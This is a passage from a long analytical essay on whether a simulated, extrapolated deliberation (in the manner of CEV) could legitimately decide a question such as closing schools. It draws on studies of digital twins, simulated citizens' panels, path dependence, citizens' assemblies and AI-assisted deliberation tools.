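The test of desirability can block even a completely honest explanation that the mother would have liked to hear. If the explanation leads to closed schools, the mother as she was at eight in the morning objects, and her objection is enough. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not let a person directly judge the process by which her preferences change. The mother would most need to judge that process, since she might dislike an argument's conclusion and still want to hear the argument.

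The operators could also tell half of the guides that the participants had condemned schools and the other half that the participants had approved of them, then give everyone the same material. If the parents in each group ended up agreeing with their guide, the result of the year of Saturdays would reflect the guides' influence. This test would require temporarily deceiving the guides, and it would not detect bias in the material.

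None of these checks would reliably detect an omission. A parent who receives a clear and truthful but one-sided summary can understand it, respond to its reasons, feel free to stop at any time and never regret anything. The simplest remedy may be to let opponents of the verdict write their own summary. Some participants presumably still defended schools in year 1000, or could at least still make the case for them.

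Parents could also inspect random pages of the record. At 300 words a page, one participant's thousand years of talk fill about 88 million pages. Suppose the official summary leaves out an objection that takes up 1,750 of them, or about one page in 50,000. A parent who reads ten random pages will almost certainly miss it. If 10,000 parents read ten pages each, the chance that at least one of them reads a page containing it is about 86 percent (1 − e⁻²), and the operators can't tell in advance which omissions will be found. That parent would still have to recognise the objection. She probably would if the page came from year 90. In a conversation from year 800, between people who have known each other for centuries, the objection might be a single remark that everyone present understood but that she would take for a joke.

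## Whether simulated participants would reach what the real ones would

A parent could understand the whole record and still doubt that it applies to her. Even if the summary is fair, the simulated participants might have argued in ways that the real population never would. She could then learn nothing about herself from their agreement.

The model may be inaccurate, so that the real population would have kept its schools after a thousand years of thought. Or the real population could have reached any of several conclusions, depending on who spoke first and who made friends with whom. Better engineering could make the model more accurate, but it couldn't produce a single right forecast if none exists.

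Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, require only that a group's decision procedure produce an equivalent outcome when a simulated representative takes the person's place. They fine-tuned language models (trained them further on examples) to stand in for people in a search for consensus, and report that this is feasible. By their standard, the mother's counterpart could phrase everything differently from her and still represent her accurately. But checking this requires knowing what outcome the group would have reached if the mother herself had taken part.

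### Predicting one person's answers

The nearest thing today to a simulated participant is a "digital twin", a language model that receives information about a particular person and answers questions as she would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours. They also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated the surveys and games two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

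| Source of the predicted answer | Matches with the person's own answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these twins reached about 92 percent of people's own consistency (72.8 / 79.5), up from 85 percent in the original version. Giving everybody the most common answer would reach 75 percent on the same measure. The twin covers about two-thirds of the distance from that baseline to the person's own consistency, which is a more informative way to judge it. This is still impressive for a twin built from a two-hour interview and some surveys.

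The twins did worse at predicting what people do with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information had an average error of 0.29 in predicting people's choices in the games. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins favoured the highest-earning choices more than people did. If a mother's values show in what she gives up for her son as well as in what she tells an interviewer, her twin may have learned only the part of her values that she talks about.

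Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, report much weaker results. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twin and person was 0.20, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' answers were no more accurate than those of a model given only people's demographics (0.748 against 0.746, where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629).

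The results differ partly because the two groups measured different things. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes, while Peng and colleagues chose subjects far from anything in the twins' files. A thousand-year deliberation would raise many such subjects.

Twins also tend to be more rational than people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins on 16 effects from research on human judgement, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one scenario, around 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather let harm happen than risk causing it. With five of the models, fewer than 10 percent of twins refused.

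Some parents would call their reluctance to cause harm a principle, and they might still hold it after centuries of argument. A defender of extrapolation might welcome a twin that never had this reluctance, since the process is supposed to remove people's mistakes, but such a twin can't show whether its original would have given the reluctance up.

### Simulated deliberation beside the real thing

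Very few studies compare a simulated deliberation with how people changed their minds in a real one. The most direct comparison uses a 2017 Korean citizens' panel on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among the panel members who took a side, 57.0 percent favoured resuming at the start, 59.3 percent after studying the materials, and 59.2 percent after a three-day session.

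Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, simulated this panel with six language models. For each model, they made 498 agents from real survey records, giving each agent one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents then debated in groups of six for three rounds. Before the debate, support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 percent across the models. Afterwards, a majority of agents in all six models favoured halting, contrary to the real panel's result.

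The agents also seem to have had little influence on each other. Jang and colleagues ran the same agents as "sealed monologues", where each saw only its own earlier words, and the results came within 9 percentage points of those from the debates. In transcripts of related debates about environmental and family policy, however, the agents answered each other's points more often with each round, and the quality of discussion was about as high in groups where nobody changed sides as in groups where many did. A parent who read random pages of such a transcript would probably find it convincing.

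In another version, each agent received a line restating its person's real original answer. Five of the six models then ended with a majority for resuming, mostly because the agents took the side they were told. So an engineer could have reversed the verdict by adding or leaving out that one line.

The test was somewhat unfair to the simulation, because five facts are very little to know about a person, and the real panel also had moderators and experts to question. A working model of each citizen's brain might do far better. But the result is a reason not to judge a simulated deliberation by how thoughtful it sounds.

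Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, simulated voters from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters deliberated about national policy. They gave the simulated voters balanced briefings and compared their changes of opinion with those of the real voters on 72 questions. On questions about the opposing party, the real voters became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on an 11-point scale, while GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, by 0.50 points. With three other models, hostility fell five to seven times as much as it did among the real voters, and with a fifth it hardly changed.

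Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. In both models they tested this way, hostility fell by 0.75 points, more than three times the drop among the real voters. Simulated participants can evidently change their minds for reasons unrelated to the arguments. The comparison is imperfect, since the real voters spent time in moderated discussions and the main simulation consisted only of reading.

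Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) made a simulated twin of each participant in *DEBATE*, a collection of real conversations among 2,788 people in groups of four, and had the twins hold the same discussions. The twins converged on a shared opinion much more strongly than the people had. Further training on the human conversations brought the twins' behaviour closer to people's, even on topics absent from the training, but the twins still updated their beliefs differently from people. This suggests that engineers could improve simulated participants by training them on real deliberation. However, the sessions lasted about half an hour, and there are no records of thousand-year deliberations to train on.

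### From this afternoon to the year 1000

Even a twin that matched all of the mother's answers today might be a poor guide to her later values. Imagine two models of her that both predict she supports schools, trusts teachers and would vote for a larger education budget. In one model, her support depends on her belief that children need schools to learn to read, while in the other it comes from happy memories of her own school. No survey question so far has distinguished the two. In year 90, the participants find an easy way to teach reading at home. The first version of her loses interest in schools, and the second defends them as warmly as ever.

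Small errors can also grow. Suppose opinion about schools is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and a model drifts from the truth by 0.01 points a year. After five years the error is 0.05 points, which no survey of one person could detect, but after a thousand years it is 10 points, the whole length of the scale.

The drift is much less serious if something keeps pulling opinion back toward a particular position. Suppose that each year the participants correct 5 percent of the accumulated error, perhaps because they are repeatedly reminded of the facts about children. The error then levels off at 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2 points, like the gap between reports in the staged run. With these invented numbers, a flaw in the model that would otherwise ruin the forecast barely matters. The operators can't tell from today's survey which case applies, because that depends on whether real deliberation would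 settle on a particular position.

Studies that follow the same people over time offer a slightly better test. Zhang and Ma used surveys that tracked Americans through the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave the twins the date and a description of what was happening in the country. The twins usually recognised the events, but the information did not consistently improve their predictions. Researchers could test a longer interval by building a twin from someone's statements in 1990 and using it to predict her opinions in 2020. They would have to keep the model from using training data about the intervening years, and even accurate predictions would cover only 3 percent of the mother's thousand years.

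### The same arguments in a different order

An accurate model of the mother could still reach opposite verdicts depending on the order of the arguments. Suppose she rates her support for schools at 60 out of 100 and then hears two arguments. One is that no adult has the right to direct a child's day. The other is that some children are safe only because they go to school, where a teacher may notice their bruises. Whichever she hears first moves her by 30 points and changes how she thinks about the question, so the other moves her by only 10.

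| Order | After the first argument | After the second | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom, then safety | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 + 10 = 40 | Close the schools |
| Safety, then freedom | 60 + 30 = 90 | 90 − 10 = 80 | Keep them |

If she has already come to care about freedom, she sees the bruises as a reason to hire more social workers. But if she has been thinking about the bruises, talk of freedom sounds to her like something only people with happy homes would say. She hears the same arguments in both cases and makes no mistake of fact or logic. This is path dependence, where the outcome of reflection depends on the order of the arguments, the people taking part or the starting point. Carlsmith's doubt about choosing between idealising procedures therefore arises even after everyone has settled on one.

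More time might remove the effect. She could hear both arguments again every year, notice how their order had affected her, and correct for it. But the argument she heard first could also influence whom she spends time with. Suppose she starts with two friends, one who defends schools and one who opposes them, and every year one of her friends, chosen at random, introduces her to somebody who shares that friend's opinion. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn.

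After several centuries, the share of opponents among her friends hardly changes from year to year, so her circle appears to have reached a settled view. But at the outset, every share from almost none to almost all was equally likely. Opponents end up as more than three-quarters of her friends in about a quarter of runs, and as less than one-quarter in about as many. A participant in the year 1000 would see a stable consensus and could easily mistake it for the conclusion everyone was bound to reach.

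Unlike any real society, the operators can remedy this by running history again. Twenty runs of a thousand years would take about a week. If schools lost in nineteen of them, the order of arguments would not matter much, but if schools lost in only eleven, the result announced at 4:45 p.m. would have been close to a coin toss.

Agreement among runs is good evidence only if it doesn't come from the model's own leanings. Jang and colleagues simulated policy debates in which some groups started unanimously on one side, some unanimously on the other, and some evenly split. On six of seven questions, the groups finished close together wherever they had started. But they finished on the side that most of the agents had chosen when surveyed before any discussion, so the convergence may reflect the model's initial leaning rather than the agents' reasoning. If a model already leaned toward one answer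 about schools, twenty runs could agree for the same reason.

### Whether different people would agree

The real participants also have to agree with each other. In the forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, the AI researcher Armstrong argues that this becomes harder the further their values are extrapolated. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but they differ more when they vote or give to charity. If each of them could redesign the universe, the others would find the result terrible. CEV asks what we would want if we were more like the people we wish we were, and Armstrong expects this condition to draw on the ideals that divide the three most.

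Armstrong suggests reversing the order by first finding out what humanity agrees on and then extrapolating. Parents today might agree that children should be safe, have friends and learn to read, which seems a good place to start. But nearly all of them also agree that children should go to school, so schooling, the practice the run is supposed to examine, would become one of its premises.

One reply to the post is that the extrapolation should rely on concrete situations people would live in, so that their abstract ideals would have little influence. The running case does some of this, since the participants try out life without schools. A Marxist and a libertarian who each spend ten years in a town run on their own principles may both end up with milder opinions.

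There are other reasons to hope for convergence. People disagree about many facts, such as whether children who start reading late catch up, and more knowledge would settle some of these disputes. If there are moral truths, people who think carefully for long enough might find them. To converge, they would also have to care about what they found, because a father could accept that schooling wrongs his son and still prefer to have his days free. People who still disagreed could compromise. One commenter on Armstrong's post calls this the obvious way for CEV to converge and points to a historical trend towards cooperation.

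But cooperation doesn't show that people have a common goal. Other commenters object that CEV assumes a shared core of values, and that social life makes people behave alike much faster than it makes them value the same things. Drivers in one country keep to the same side of the road, though they are going to different places. If a simulation removed the risk of a collision, they would have no reason to stay on that side. The parents' agreement about schools may similarly depend on employers, laws and working hours, all of which could disappear from the simulation within a few subjective decades.

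### Acting only where the outcomes agree

Yudkowsky allowed for this kind of disagreement, since he thought CEV should act only where extrapolated wishes agree and otherwise leave the choice open. He also thought a population might be easier to predict than a person. He imagined an approximate extrapolation that gives a 99 percent probability that a perfect one would show between 78 and 82 percent of people agreeing on some proposition. He thought this might be enough to act on, even if nobody could say which individuals were in the majority.

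This works if the errors about different people are independent. If each model misses its person's opinion by about 20 points in a random direction, the average over 10,000 people will typically be off by only 20 / √10,000 = 0.2 points. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the models share, and twins built on the same language model share many errors. Jang and colleagues compared how real and simulated Koreans picked their top two options from a list. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region made identical choices 4 to 8 percent of the time, while two simulated ones did so 46 to 47 percent of the time. Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer of their twins was about as accurate as the average of ten real people, which suggests that the operators could learn as much about the population's present opinion by telephoning ten parents.

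Suppose the operators had much better models, and the participants decided against schools in twelve runs out of twenty. Leaving the choice undecided would not be neutral, because the schools would stay open in the meantime, and the participants in those twelve runs would regard this as a continuing wrong. The rule also needs a threshold for how much agreement is enough, and Yudkowsky gives no figure.

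The rule also doesn't determine which extrapolation to run. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own criterion. If so, he writes, "okay. Whatever", provided people end up with a nice place to live. He adds that a bird chirping in the programmers' window could have a huge impact on humanity's destiny. This attitude may be reasonable for someone choosing among several good futures, but it is less satisfying for a mother who has lost her son's school and learns that an equally reasonable design would have kept it.

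She might prefer an AI that extrapolated each person or community separately, so nobody would have to agree. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because it can't be undone. A collective process could later decide to split into individual ones, but the individual ones couldn't change the rules under which they had been separated. A commenter on Armstrong's post who favours separate communities concedes that the designers would have to make such choices without knowing enough, and that this is "well worth being nervous about".

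### Participants who might be people

Making the models more detailed should make them more accurate, but it might also turn them into people. Suppose the participants want to know how children grow up without schools, so simulated families have to raise simulated children. If these children are too simple to be lonely, the experiment can only reproduce what the engineers assumed about loneliness. Learning anything new about it would take children so detailed that they may really be lonely. If thirty-seven of forty such experiments go badly, thirty-seven families may really have suffered.

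For a population of 100,000, the run contains 100 million years of simulated life, while the originals live through a total of about 100 years. If the simulated participants are people and only one day in a hundred is miserable, the operators will have caused a million years of misery in less than a day.

Simulated people would have claims of their own. Each remembers the eight o'clock vote on whether to run the simulation, but those who voted yes agreed to run a simulation, not to live in one. Those who voted no have simulated counterparts too. Luo and colleagues oppose simulating a population without its participation because they want to protect the people outside the simulation, and a simulated person would have an even better reason to be asked. At 4:45 p.m. the operators would also have to decide whether they may switch the machine off.

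A participant detailed enough to be a person still can't consent to the result for the original, because a person who consents does so for herself. A woman can't agree to an operation on her identical twin, however alike they are, and by the year 600 the participant and the mother are much less alike than twins. A participant too simple to be a person can't consent to anything. In both cases, the mother gets a prediction of what she would think, which doesn't count as her agreement.

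The operators would therefore do better to look for the simplest model that predicts well. Park and colleagues found that removing 80 percent of an interview reduced accuracy on the social survey by only 2.3 percentage points, so some predictions don't require anything like a complete mind. However, the participants in Jang and colleagues' simulated deliberations, which they state are not people, predicted the panel very badly.

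In 2004 Yudkowsky considered what to do if an accurate simulation of someone would have to be a person. He wrote that he can imagine other people and roughly extrapolate them without creating anybody new in his imagination. Quantum randomness makes perfect simulation impossible, he argued, so the AI would predict only the broad features of the outcome. Forbidding sentient simulations might limit how well the AI could predict individuals, but it might still be able to predict what humanity as a whole would want.

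This is a good answer for short extrapolations. Anyone can guess that Fred would choose the box with the diamond without building a second Fred. The answer is harder to believe for a thousand years of argument, because something has to come up with the arguments. Whatever does so might not need to feel anything, just as a chess program finds strong moves without caring whether it wins. Nobody knows whether something without feelings could also work out what parents would come to think about their children.

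Yudkowsky himself worried that the ban might prevent the AI from predicting people's decisions on particular moral questions, such as what counts as a sentient simulation. He ended by writing, "Ask me again about this problem in a year." The operators can't leave it to the run to decide what counts as a sentient simulation, because they need the answer before they start.

Asking the simulated participants whether they are conscious would not settle the question either. The real mother would say that she is conscious, so an accurate model of her would say so too, whether or not it is. The operators could treat the participants as people in case they are, by pausing after the first simulated minute and asking each one whether she wants to go on. Some would probably refuse. Their refusal would be better evidence of what their originals would say in their place than anything the machine produced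 later in the day, because they would have been apart from their originals for only a minute.

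## Whether people accept the results of deliberation they did not join

The parents might refuse to close the schools even if the simulation were accurate and the explanation fair, because other people deliberated for them. Nobody has tested this with a simulated population, but a few governments have asked a small group of citizens to deliberate for months and then let everybody else vote on its recommendations.

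### Three assemblies and three referendums

In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia set up a citizens' assembly to decide whether to propose a new electoral system. Warren and Gastil (2015) report in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* that organisers chose one woman and one man from each electoral district by a nearly random process. Warren and Gastil give the membership as 170, but two people from each of 79 districts would make 158, so the figure of 160 on Participedia, an online database of public participation, is probably closer. The members recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats.

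Ontario held an assembly on the same subject in 2006. Its members preferred a mixed-member system, which keeps one representative for each district and adds seats from party lists to bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of votes. Ireland's assembly, which began in 2016, considered several subjects, including the constitutional article that banned nearly all abortions.

| | British Columbia | Ontario | Ireland |
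|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 | 103 | 99 and a chair |
| Length | 10 months | 8 months | Five weekends over five months (on abortion) |
| Support within the assembly | Over 90% for the new system | 94 votes to 8 for the new system | 87% against keeping the article as it was |
| Time until the referendum | About 7 months | About 6 months | About 13 months |
| Public vote for change | 57.7% (2005) | Under 40% (2007) | 66.4% (2018) |

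British Columbia's proposal won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, according to *You Don’t Know What You Got ‘til It’s Gone*, but failed because the law required 60 percent overall. The two Canadian assemblies were about equally united, and the public had about as long to consider each proposal, so neither unity nor time explains why most voters said yes in British Columbia and no in the other province.

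Voters in British Columbia did not, on the whole, understand the proposed system. Survey research by the political scientist Fred Cutler and colleagues, which Warren and Gastil draw on, suggests that many voters instead asked who was proposing it. About three-fifths of them, whom Cutler and colleagues call "distrustful populists", wanted to know whether the assembly's members were people like themselves who had the public interest in view. More educated voters also wanted to know whether the members were competent. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote yes.

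These voters accepted the result as soon as they saw it, because they trusted the people who had reached it. Lafont would probably call much of this blind deference. Warren and Gastil reply that deciding whom to trust is a judgement citizens can make well or badly, and that nobody has time to study every question. The parents could ask the same two things about the simulated participants: whether they are competent, and whether they are people like themselves. After a thousand years of study the participants would probably seem competent, but the parents would find it much harder to call them people like themselves.

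In Ontario, hardly anyone could have trusted the assembly. *The Quiet Referendum* (LeDuc, Bastedo and Baquero, 2008) reports that very few citizens knew it existed. About two-thirds knew that a referendum was taking place, but fewer than half knew important details of the proposal. British Columbia voted on the single transferable vote again in 2009, when most people had forgotten the assembly, and support fell to 39 percent. *Referendum Blues* reports that in the province's third referendum on electoral reform, in 2018, 61.3 percent chose the existing system on a turnout of 42 percent.

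This pattern fits the idea that people accept a recommendation when they know and trust the group behind it, but doesn't prove it. People who follow politics closely may be more likely both to have heard of an assembly and to like electoral reform. Many other things also changed in British Columbia between 2005 and 2009. Voters in British Columbia also had more reason to want change than voters in Ontario. In 1996 the party with the most votes had lost the election, and in 2001 the main opposition party was left with almost no seats. In Ontario, Stephenson and Tanguay (2009) found in *Ontario’s Referendum on Proportional Representation*, the quality of provincial democracy was never a pressing issue for voters.

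New Zealand adopted a mixed-member system much like the one Ontario rejected, although the proposal came from a royal commission, which is a traditional expert inquiry. LeDuc and colleagues report that between the commission's report in 1986 and the final vote in 1993, the two main parties quarrelled over whether to hold a referendum at all, a lobby group campaigned for the proposal, and every household received a brochure about the alternatives. In a preliminary referendum 84.7 percent voted for some change, and a year later 53.9 percent approved the new system. New Zealanders had also seen the party with the most votes lose in two successive elections. So a long public argument about a problem people already recognised may matter more than whether the deliberators resemble the public.

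The Irish case supports the same conclusion. Voters put the abortion ban into the constitution in 1983 and voted on abortion again in 1992 and 2002. After the assembly reported, a parliamentary committee spent several months on its recommendations, and a long campaign followed. By 2018 most people had heard the main arguments many times, so a yes vote was closer to acceptance after reflection, and voters had done most of that reflection themselves. The assembly may have changed few minds and mainly shown politicians that public opinion had already moved.

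*Electoral reform in Ontario fails to win enough votes*, an opinion piece by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, blames the defeat on the lack of any effort to involve ordinary citizens. It argues that people are "indifferent or hostile to major changes in which they do not feel personally ..." The mother might say something similar at 4:46 p.m. But most voters in British Columbia had no part in their assembly either, and 57.7 percent of voters there still supported its proposal.

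### What the deliberators had become

Both Canadian assemblies were nearly unanimous, but they recommended different voting systems, which might have troubled a voter who trusted either one because its members agreed. LeDuc and colleagues describe several small differences that could have contributed. In British Columbia, staff suggested that members work out the details of the single transferable vote first, because it had fewer parts to design. In Ontario, members voted to start with the mixed-member system. British Columbia's members also had five months between learning and deliberating, while Ontario's had two and a half, and one commentator attributes the British Columbia assembly's turn away from a mixed-member system to the longer break. Nobody can say which difference mattered, and the provinces themselves also differ. But agreement within one assembly is weaker evidence than it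 looks if a similar assembly could agree on something else.

The members had also come to differ from the public. LeDuc and colleagues interviewed 15 of the 27 Ontario members who were under 35 and compared their answers with opinion surveys. Only 29 percent of them believed politicians had lost touch with the people, compared with 76 percent of the general population. Part of the gap probably existed from the start, since people who agree to spend their weekends on electoral reform are unusually dutiful, and all 15 said they voted in elections. But members also said their opinion of government had improved because of what they learned. If eight months can have this effect on people who go home between meetings and talk to their neighbours, a thousand years in a simulation with no outside contact could have a much larger one.

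None of these referendums shows whether people would accept an assembly's right to decide for them. A voter who disliked the single transferable vote could vote against it, so a yes vote meant she agreed with the recommendation or trusted it enough to try it. In the running case, the parents voted before the deliberation and had no vote afterwards. British Columbia's referendum would have been a closer match if the government had announced in 2004 that it would adopt whatever the assembly chose.

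### Reading what a panel found

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review gives voters information beyond a panel's reputation. About two dozen randomly chosen voters spend several days studying a proposed law on the ballot. They then write a one-page statement with their main findings, the arguments on each side and the number of panel members who support the proposal. The state prints the statement in a pamphlet that it sends to every household with a registered voter.

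In 2010 one panel voted 21 to 3 against longer mandatory prison sentences, which nearly 70 percent of the public supported. Warren and Gastil report an online experiment in which two-thirds of voters who saw only the official information, or nothing at all, favoured the measure, compared with 40 percent of those who read the panel's one-page statement. This is acceptance after explanation, but the statement gave both the panel's reasons and its 21–3 vote, so the experiment can't show which of them changed people's minds.

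Reading the statement also made people less certain how to vote and more likely to think they needed more information. That is good if the aim is to get people thinking, and it is roughly how Lafont would want the public to use a panel. Voters still passed the sentencing measure. Only about 40 percent of them had heard of the panels that year, and not all of those had read the statement.

Familiarity seems to have helped a little. By 2014, 54 percent of voters had heard of the panels, and about 36 percent of all voters had read a statement. In an online survey that year, 48 percent rated the quality of the panels' judgements as good or very good. The same share gave criminal juries that rating, compared with 36 percent for the state legislature and 19 percent for Congress. These ratings measure perceived legitimacy in general, not how supporters of longer sentences rated the panel that voted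 21 to 3 against their position.

### Approving of a method that reaches the wrong answer

*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States to find out whether people's approval of a method depends on liking its results. Respondents disagreed sharply about moral questions. About 20 percent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45 percent strongly disagreed. Most people who did not think it immoral said they would keep that opinion even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. Over 80 percent thought they were unlikely to change a moral belief in the next ten years.

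Respondents then rated seven ways of completing a sentence that began "A good social policy ...".

| "A good social policy ..." | Average response |
|---|---|
| Is created by a representative body, such as an elected government | Agreement; also the most popular choice when people picked a favourite |
| Comes from thinking really long about the issue | Agreement |
| Is the result of a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree | Agreement |
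| Maximises happiness | Agreement |
| Is one that most people consent to | Agreement |
| Is created by a team of world-class experts | Slight agreement, closer to neutral |
| Is one that my friends and family agree with | Slight agreement, closer to neutral |

Next, the respondents imagined a future society that sounds much like the simulation at its best. Everyone in it is much smarter than the smartest people today and better educated than today's professors, has all their physical needs met, considers every perspective, and wants to find the best solution. Approval of the methods rose in this scenario. It fell when the researchers added that the method had reached a conclusion opposite to the respondent's own moral belief, and fell further when that belief was about abortion. Even then, respondents on average approved of every method except asking friends and family.

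So approval depended partly on the outcome, but most of these methods kept some support without it. This gives some hope that people could agree on a procedure before they know its result. However, the respondents were giving something like advance consent to an imaginary method, and they knew only one fact about its answer. They did not have to live under that answer or examine it in detail. Many of them also know people who disagree with them about abortion, so the opposite view would have been more familiar to them than a view hardly anyone holds, such as that it is wrong to send children to school.

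The respondents may also have doubted that the method would go against them. On average, they expected each method to produce results somewhat closer to their own views, and those who expected this most tended to approve more. The correlations were all below 0.5, so wishful thinking probably explains only part of the support. Even people who did not expect to change their own minds thought highly of long reflection, perhaps because they expected it to change other people's.

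Hobbhahn and Landgrebe ran a second survey to see whether they could eliminate the support. Rewording the answers or reminding people to be truthful made little difference. Support fell when the decision-makers held different moral or political views from the respondent, or when the researchers reminded people that decision-makers have flaws. Similarly, voters in British Columbia wanted to know whether the assembly's members were like them.

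Support was much lower when Hobbhahn and Landgrebe described the same ideal society but made all the decision-makers AI systems, just as clever, educated, fair and well-meaning as the humans in the original description. This was the largest relevant change in support. The two descriptions were tested in different surveys, but both groups answered the basic questions similarly, so a difference between the samples is unlikely to explain the gap. The simulated participants fall somewhere between the humans and the AIs in these descriptions, and many parents might stop listening if they heard that "the machine decided".

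People might object less to an AI that carries out a human procedure than to one that makes the decision. *Aligned with who?*, a 2023 forum post about a third survey by the same researchers, reports their conclusion that respondents may be open to AI systems built to follow "reflection procedures", or processes for arriving at better values. If so, the operators would do better to describe the run as the parents' own deliberation carried out by a computer. But the mother's objections to her counterpart show that the accuracy of this description is disputed.

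### When AI helps people deliberate

So far, AI has played a smaller part in real deliberations, usually interviewing people or drafting statements for them. In Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 500 Americans told a chatbot what an AI system should consider when answering a difficult request. The requests included one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework and one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The method, called moral graph elicitation, has four steps.

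1. The chatbot asks about choices the participant has made and what she paid attention to when making them. If she begins with a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan is meant to protect.
2. It writes her answer up as a "values card", which she can edit until it seems right.
3. A language model writes short stories about imaginary people who move from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
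4. If most participants agree that the person did, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. Together, the arrows form a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations.

Afterwards, the researchers showed each participant her own value beside one from the map that people had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. Eighty-nine percent thought their value's position was fair. These people had taken part in the process, and they accepted the result as soon as they saw it. The display may have made them more likely to accept it, because everyone could see a value ranked below her own. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether the right group of people had been consulted, or what the public would think of an AI system trained on the map.

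For the parents, the stories are more relevant than the 89 percent figure. Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants could judge a change from one value to another without having lived through it, and that they mostly agreed on which direction was wiser. So the operators could break the thousand years of simulated deliberation into several hundred small changes, write a story about each and ask the parents to judge them. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest something similar for a superintelligent AI, which could add new arrows from one value to a wiser one for humans to check. They prefer this to CEV, which they think treats people as black boxes.

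But the language model was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so people may have approved because the story was well told. A fairer test would give half the participants a story in which the changes run in the opposite direction and see whether they approve of that too. The method also assumes that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, people who hold A will accept C. Klingefjord and colleagues have evidence for one such step and say that more research is needed. A chain of several hundred steps could fail in the same way as the one from V0 to V1000.

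The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, helps a group write a statement that its members can support. Each person writes an opinion, the system drafts several group statements and predicts how each member would rank them, and the group criticises the favourite before the system revises it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in Britain and reported in 2024 that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time, and that groups were less divided afterwards. Because the participants had supplied the opinions and criticisms themselves, this doesn't show that people who took no part would also have liked the statements.

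People who haven't tried such systems seem wary of them. In 2025 the political scientists Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported an experiment in which 1,850 people in Germany read about deliberations where either humans or AI did tasks such as moderating. People were less willing to join the versions with AI and expected them to be of lower quality. This is evidence about advance consent, and it agrees with the drop in support that Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found. The wariness might fade with experience, as participants' opinions of the Habermas Machine suggest, but the parents in the running case would have no such experience at eight in the morning.

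### Making losers feel better about losing

Political scientists use "losers' consent" to mean the willingness of people who don't get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried to increase it in an experiment with 181 Americans. Everyone voted on three proposals about work, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, and then saw the group's decision. The researchers arranged for the decision to go against each person every time.

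About half the participants had first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a chart of other people's predicted positions before they learned the decision. Those who saw the chart had to open at least three of its profiles, where they could hear recordings of people describing experiences relevant to the proposal, such as a nurse talking about staff shortages.

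Among people who had not been interviewed, those who saw the chart trusted the decision more by 0.71 standard deviations and felt they understood it better by 0.77. They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it (0.34), though that result was less certain. Their opinions of the proposals did not change meaningfully, so they were readier to accept a decision they still thought was wrong. This suggests that the operators might gain more by letting parents hear the participants talk about their lives than by sending them another argument against schools.

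People who had given an interview felt more heard, but the chart raised their trust much less, by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees had become more invested in the process and so took the loss harder. If so, involving the parents more might make some of them angrier when the verdict went against them. That would not be a reason to leave them out, since people can have a right to take part even if it makes losing more painful.

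The experiment also shows how much perceived legitimacy can differ from actual legitimacy. To make each decision believable, Fulay and colleagues chose which profiles appeared on the chart so that the average matched the result they had planned. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. The opinions were real, but the selection created the majority. One participant who had not seen the chart correctly complained that the process was "rigged". Participants who saw the chart were more trusting on average, even though they had more reason to be suspicious.

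This was a reasonable way to test how people react to losing, but dishonest operators could choose which voices from the simulation to present, just as they could choose among summaries. High trust after such a presentation would be poor evidence that the operators had any right to close the schools.

The design does not show how much people's acceptance depended on the outcome, because everybody lost and there were no winners to compare them with. In a later interview, one participant said of winning a vote that "they must have listened", and added that they would not have felt heard if they had lost. The decisions were also imaginary, so people gave up nothing by abiding by them.

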